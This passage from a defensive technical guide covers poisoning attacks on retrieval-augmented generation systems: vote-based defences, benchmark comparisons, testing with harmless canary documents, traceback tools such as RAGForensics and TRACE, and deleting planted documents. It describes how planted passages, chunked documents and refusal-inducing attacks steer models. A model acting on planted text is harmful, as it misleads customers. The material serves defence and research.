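1. The model answers from each passage alone, and the software drops passages that don't help.
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Ten answers make 45 pairs.
3. The software finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
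4. The language model answers the question from the passages in that set.

In the vote example with two planted passages, this would select the five that contain the 30-day figure. With six planted, it would select those six and discard the genuine ones. The model's input would then contain only the planted figure, whereas an ordinary system would have included both.

This method loses little on a clean collection. With nothing planted, its results ranged from about 1 point below an ordinary system's to 6 points above. Shen and colleagues then planted one passage with an instruction to the model. These are the accuracy figures for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, with ten passages:

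| System | Nothing planted | One planted at rank 1 | One planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The guarantee for ReliabilityRAG depends on how well the smaller model detects contradictions. If that model makes no mistakes, the method works as long as fewer than half of the relevant passages are planted. If it makes some mistakes, the proof allows at most one-fifth to be planted, and the chance of failure becomes small only with a large number of passages. For ten passages, the researchers relied on simulations, in which the method withstood up to about three planted passages. The simulations assumed that the smaller model wrongly reported a contradiction in 5% of pairs of genuine answers and missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between a genuine and a planted answer.

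The guarantee also assumes that a planted passage contradicts the genuine ones. A passage that states a false refund period does, but one that gives the correct period and adds a scammer's phone number may not, if the genuine passages don't mention a number.

Comparing every possible set takes too long with hundreds of passages, so the software draws 20 samples of two passages each, favouring more reliable sources, and applies the same test to the 20 resulting answers. If planted passages hold 10% of the total weight, the probability that a sample is clean, meaning it contains none of them, is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance that fewer than half of the samples are clean is then at most about 2%. If planted passages hold 30% of the weight, the probability of a clean sample falls to 49%, and the guarantee no longer applies.

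In the tests, each passage had 10% less weight than the one ranked above it, so planted passages in the first four of 50 places would hold about 35% of the weight. Shen and colleagues think planted passages are unlikely to rank that high in web search, because search companies have spent decades making high ranks hard to manipulate. But in a document store that ranks by text alone, a planted document that repeats the question is likely to be at the top. The method also allows weights based on provenance, and the operator of such a store should use those instead, for example by giving the policy wiki more weight than support tickets.

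*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes another provably robust way of combining passages. Defences without a guarantee of robustness can do badly against newer attacks. Nie and colleagues tested their texts designed for chunking against four other published defences, and the attack still succeeded 65% to 86% of the time.

Chunking can also undermine a vote, because these guarantees count passages, not documents. A long planted document cut into six chunks could take six of the ten places and win the vote. RobustRAG can group passages together, but it does so by neighbouring rank, not by source. An operator with good provenance records could give each document or each author a single vote. An attacker would then have to get documents in through several sources, rather than write one long document.

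## Testing an index, tracing a bad answer and removing its source

Published results vary so much with the collection, the encoder and the wording of the questions that operators need to test their own index rather than assume a paper's figures will hold for it. Some planted documents will get in anyway, so operators also need a way to find the document behind a wrong answer and remove it completely.

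### Testing on a copy

A test document in the live index could end up in a real customer's answer, so the operator should test on a copy. The copy needs the same chunking, encoder, search settings and language model as the live system, or the results won't apply to that system. It should run in an isolated environment where the test agent can't send emails, issue refunds or write to the live agent's notes.

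The operator can test the index with the few hundred marked questions collected for choosing a search method, or with new ones drawn from past logs with personal details removed. If the agent rewrites questions before searching, it should also do so during the test.

Test documents should be harmless and easy to recognise. For the refund question, one could be an ordinary page that gives the refund period as 47 days, a figure that appears nowhere else in the document store. If an answer contains "47 days", the figure almost certainly came from the test document. Each test document also carries a label so that software can count and delete these documents. The label is in a field that neither the search nor the model reads, so it doesn't affect their scores.

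Dahal and Xiong run each question under four conditions: with and without planted documents, and in each case with and without the defence. Everything else stays the same. Suppose the kitchen-appliance company tests a filter this way on 200 questions, with one test document for each. These results are invented:

| Number of questions | Nothing planted, no filter | Nothing planted, filter | Planted, no filter | Planted, filter |
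|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test document in the top five (exposure) | 0 | 0 | 150 | 60 |
| No correct document in the top five (lost evidence) | 20 | 50 | 30 | 52 |
| Answer repeats the test document's claim as true | 0 | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| Answer is correct | 170 | 140 | 95 | 125 |

The filter cuts attack success from 40% to 15%, but when nothing is planted, it loses 30 correct answers out of 200. If attackers have planted documents for one in every 1,000 questions that customers ask, then out of 100,000 questions the filter gains about 15 correct answers and loses about 15,000. The company might still want it for questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as how to install a gas cooker, but it needs all four rows to decide, because attack success alone doesn't include the lost answers.

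A few hundred questions can't rule out a small risk. If none of 200 attacked questions produces the planted answer, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. Answers also vary from one run to the next, so it's worth asking each question several times.

### Why one success rate misleads

Dahal and Xiong's results show that a single rate can leave out a lot. One defence they tested was an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters the retrieved passages and then has the model compare the rest with its own knowledge. In the HotpotQA test described earlier, text matching found the planted answer in 60 of 100 replies without the defence and in the same number with it.

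The defence had changed 40 replies. The planted answer disappeared from 20 and appeared in 20 others. The researchers read all 40 pairs and judged that 16 of the disappearances were real improvements. Of the 20 replies where the planted answer newly appeared, 6 endorsed it and 14 questioned or rejected it. By the judge model's count, endorsements fell from 35 to 11. TrustRAG therefore looks like the best of the three defences by number of endorsements, even though it looks useless if we count every appearance of the planted answer in the same saved replies.

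Another of the three simply told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. This made things worse, raising judged endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

The runs with nothing planted help show which apparent successes the attack actually caused. For 17 of the 100 HotpotQA questions, the reply contained the attacker's answer before anyone had planted anything, so the attack newly caused only 46 of the 60 apparent successes. These runs should also show how a defence affects ordinary answers, but here the judge often couldn't determine whether an answer was correct. On 200 other HotpotQA questions, this happened with 147 of TrustRAG's answers, compared with 80 from the system without a defence. An operator should probably have people grade at least some of the answers.

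The number of planted documents can also reverse a result. Two detectors that looked for unusual patterns in retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 replies containing the planted answer when there was one planted passage, but none of 96 when there were five. This is probably because five planted passages can fill all five places in the retrieved results, and then none stands out.

### What the benchmarks found about defences

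The RAG Security Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025, compares 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. These are the results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG and for JamOracle, which tries to make the model refuse to answer:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG: planted answer | PoisonedRAG: correct answer | JamOracle: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
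| None | 62% | 27% | 87% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 25% | 97% |
| Removing text a language model finds improbable | 60% | 27% | 88% |
| Removing unusually large embeddings | 61% | 27% | 87% |
| InstructRAG (the model reasons about which passages to trust) | 57% | 39% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG (the model weighs passages against its own knowledge) | 58% | 39% | 1% |
| RobustRAG (separate answers, then combined) | 31% | 43% | 11% |
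| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 1% |

Rewording and the two filters for abnormal text had almost no effect. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminated the refusals but barely reduced the false answers. TrustRAG did best by far, although nearly a third of its answers were still not correct.

The benchmark also incidentally shows how much defences can reduce accuracy when an attack fails. An attack called Phantom failed to get its documents retrieved on Natural Questions, and 99% of the answers were correct without a defence, compared with 82% with TrustRAG and 84% with RobustRAG.

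Adding correct documents helped more than most of the defences. The expanded question sets include extra texts that contain the right answer. With no defence in place, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of these texts and to 3% with a large number. The success rate of the most persistent attack, a version of CorruptRAG, fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. A company can apply this by stating its refund period on several relevant pages, but it then has to update all of them when the period changes.

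Later work casts doubt on the defence results. Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's first filtering stage rejected an average of 24% of genuine documents across four collections. On a medical collection, it initially caught all the planted documents. But those documents differed from genuine ones in a superficial way unrelated to their claims, and when the researchers removed that difference, the filter missed 83% of them.

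Kumar and Sahaym's own detector had a similar problem. After the change, it let through 98.6% of the planted documents at its set threshold, even though it still gave the planted document the higher score in about 95% of comparisons between a planted document and a genuine one. An operator should therefore measure a detector's misses, as well as its false alarms, at the exact setting they plan to use.

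### Watching what the index returns

A test shows how the index handles documents the operator planted. To find documents planted by someone else, the operator can monitor which documents the live index returns for which questions. A document planted to influence answers about refunds may rarely appear for questions about anything else.

Thornton turned this into a score in *Semantic Chameleon*. The score is the number of times searches return a document for sensitive questions, divided by the number of times they return it for all questions. A document returned 18 times for sensitive questions and twice for others scores 0.9. The operator has to decide which questions count as sensitive, such as those about payments or passwords.

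Genuine documents can score highly too, since a refund policy should appear almost only for refund questions, so the threshold has to be strict. Thornton set it to flag 0.01% of genuine documents, or about 7 false alarms each time the software checks the 67,941 computer security posts. At that setting, the software found 16.7% of the planted documents.

Suppose five of the documents in that collection are planted. On average, the software finds 0.83 of them (5 × 0.167) and raises 6.8 false alarms. Only about one alert in nine is real, even though the false-alarm rate sounds tiny, and at least four of the five planted documents usually stay in the index.

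The same method did much better on 96,561 encyclopedia articles, where it found 66.7% of the planted documents with about 10 false alarms. If five documents were planted, it would find about 3.3 of them, so about one alert in four would be real. Few encyclopedia articles are about computer security, so planted documents are easier to spot there. The comparison used only nine attacks on each collection, so both detection rates are rough.

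Looking for documents with unusual words raised the detection rate on the security posts to 66.7% but produced 68 false alarms, so about one alert in 21 would be real. Seven alerts are few enough to read, and a reviewer can mark genuine documents as checked so they aren't flagged again. But monitoring can't find a document planted for a question nobody has asked yet, and an absence of alerts is weak evidence that the index is clean.

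### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Often the first sign of a planted document is a complaint about an answer. The operator then has a question and a false answer to start from. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system called RAGForensics that uses them in four steps:

1. It searches for the question again and takes the top-k passages.
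2. A language model judges whether each passage encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The system sets aside the passages that do and searches again, so that others move up.
4. It stops when it has k passages that don't encourage the answer.

The repeated search matters because more planted passages may rank just below the top-k, and one can be enough to produce the planted answer. When Dahal and Xiong planted five passages per question on Natural Questions, at least one of the five could do so alone in 91 of 92 cases.

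The researchers tested RAGForensics on three attacks and three collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the passages correctly, missing at most 3.2% of the planted ones and wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the genuine ones.

RAGForensics can't trace an attack that aims for any wrong answer instead of a particular one. It also relies on honest and accurate reports of wrong answers. If a customer reports a correct answer of 30 days as wrong, the system will look for passages that support 30 days and flag the real policy. Someone should therefore confirm that the reported answer is false before deleting anything.

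Several of the same researchers later found that RAGForensics fails when a planted text disguises its connection to the answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe its successor, RAGOrigin, which gives each passage a score with three parts: how close its embedding is to the question's, how well its content matches the question, and how much it makes the model favour the reported answer. RAGOrigin then sorts the passages into two groups by score, so nobody has to choose a threshold. The researchers report high accuracy against 15 attacks on seven collections, the largest of which holds 16.7 million texts.

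*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that runs before the model answers and doesn't need a complaint to start it. TRACE calculates which words in each retrieved passage influence the model most and looks for ones that recur in several passages. If a second calculation confirms the pattern, TRACE raises an alert. The recurring words often include the planted answer, so the operator knows what to search for. TRACE uses the model's internal values, so an operator can't run it on a model they can reach only through a company's ordinary interface.

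TRACE caught 95% to 100% of the attacks in a comparison using three small models, while RAGForensics caught 85% to 99% and took longer. But the comparison used TRACE's most sensitive setting and didn't include false-alarm rates. At a more balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, that means about 150 false alarms for every attack caught. The researchers therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screen.

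TRACE can also raise false alarms when genuine passages agree with each other. Its false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. This is a problem because extra correct documents are among the better protections against poisoning. TRACE also isn't designed to catch a single planted document, since it looks for words that recur across several.

All these methods work on whole passages, but an attacker may have added only one sentence to a genuine page. Deleting the whole chunk loses good information, while leaving the sentence in place means later searches can retrieve it again. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) narrows down the location of the harmful text by hiding parts of the retrieved text and rerunning the question to see whether the wrong answer goes away. This method needs a log from the time of the original answer, including document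 identifiers, chunk boundaries and the exact text the model received. Without that log, the operator can only repeat the search, and the index may have changed since then.

### Removing the document and keeping it out

Once the operator has found the document, they should save a copy outside the searchable store for the investigation and then correct or delete the original at its source. If they leave the original unchanged, the connector will probably copy it back at the next update. They should then delete every chunk of the document and its copies from every index that holds them. A store with hybrid retrieval may keep its word index and its vectors in separate systems, so one deletion may not cover both.

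Deleting a document often doesn't erase it straight away. Lucene stores its index in segments that it doesn't rewrite, so it only marks the document as deleted and skips it in searches, according to Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*. The data stays on disk until Lucene merges that segment into a new one. By default, a segment at the maximum size of 5 GB isn't eligible for merging until half its documents are deleted. A reply in the OpenSearch forum thread *Indices become bloated not deleting deleted docs and old doc versions* describes the same behaviour in OpenSearch.

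A document marked as deleted can't reach the model, so the delay before a merge removes it is mostly harmless. Its words still count in BM25's rarity values until then, but Elastic says the effect on scores is usually minor.

It is more important to check that the deletion worked. According to Elastic's *Delete a document*, a deletion becomes visible to searches only after the index refreshes. If an index uses a custom routing value to decide which part of it holds a document, a delete request without the right value deletes nothing. The operator should look the document up by its identifier and also run the reported question on the live index. Other search engines work differently, so operators who use one should check its documentation.

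Sometimes the data has to be erased from the disk, for example because it contains personal information. Elastic's *Many deleted docs* recommends a forced merge to remove deleted documents. But according to the older Elastic post, a forced merge by default affects only segments in which more than 10% of the documents are deleted, so one planted document in a large segment could survive it. Building a new index from the cleaned collection takes longer but is more reliable.

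The false claim may survive outside the index. The software may have cached the answer, and the agent may have saved a note that the refund period is 90 days without recording the source. The operator should therefore search caches, summaries and notes for the claim as well as for the document's identifier. Restoring an old backup can also bring the document back.

To keep a removed document from returning to the index, the operator can block its address and hash. A hash block stops only exact copies, so until someone knows how the document got in, a person should check new documents from the same source before they are indexed.

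Most of this is possible only if the system kept the right provenance records beforehand:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Source address, connector and last editor | Correcting the original and finding other documents from the same account |
| Document identifier, version and hash | Finding exact copies and blocking their return |
| Parent document of each chunk | Deleting every chunk |
| Dates when the document entered and left the index | Working out which answers it could have affected |
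| Queries, retrieved passages and exact model input for each answer | Tracing the answer and rerunning the question |
| Source documents for each note, summary and cached answer | Clearing out what the agent derived from the document |

Finally, the operator reruns the reported question in several wordings, along with every other logged question for which the model received the document. Removing planted passages usually stops the planted answers. When Dahal and Xiong took all five passages out of the model's input, 87 of the 90 planted answers that the passages had caused disappeared on Natural Questions, as did 74 of 79 on HotpotQA. If a wrong answer persists, the store may contain another false document, or the model may have learned the error in training.

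The same log shows which customers received the wrong answer and what the agent did as a result. If the agent told a customer they had 90 days to return a toaster, the company has to contact that customer.
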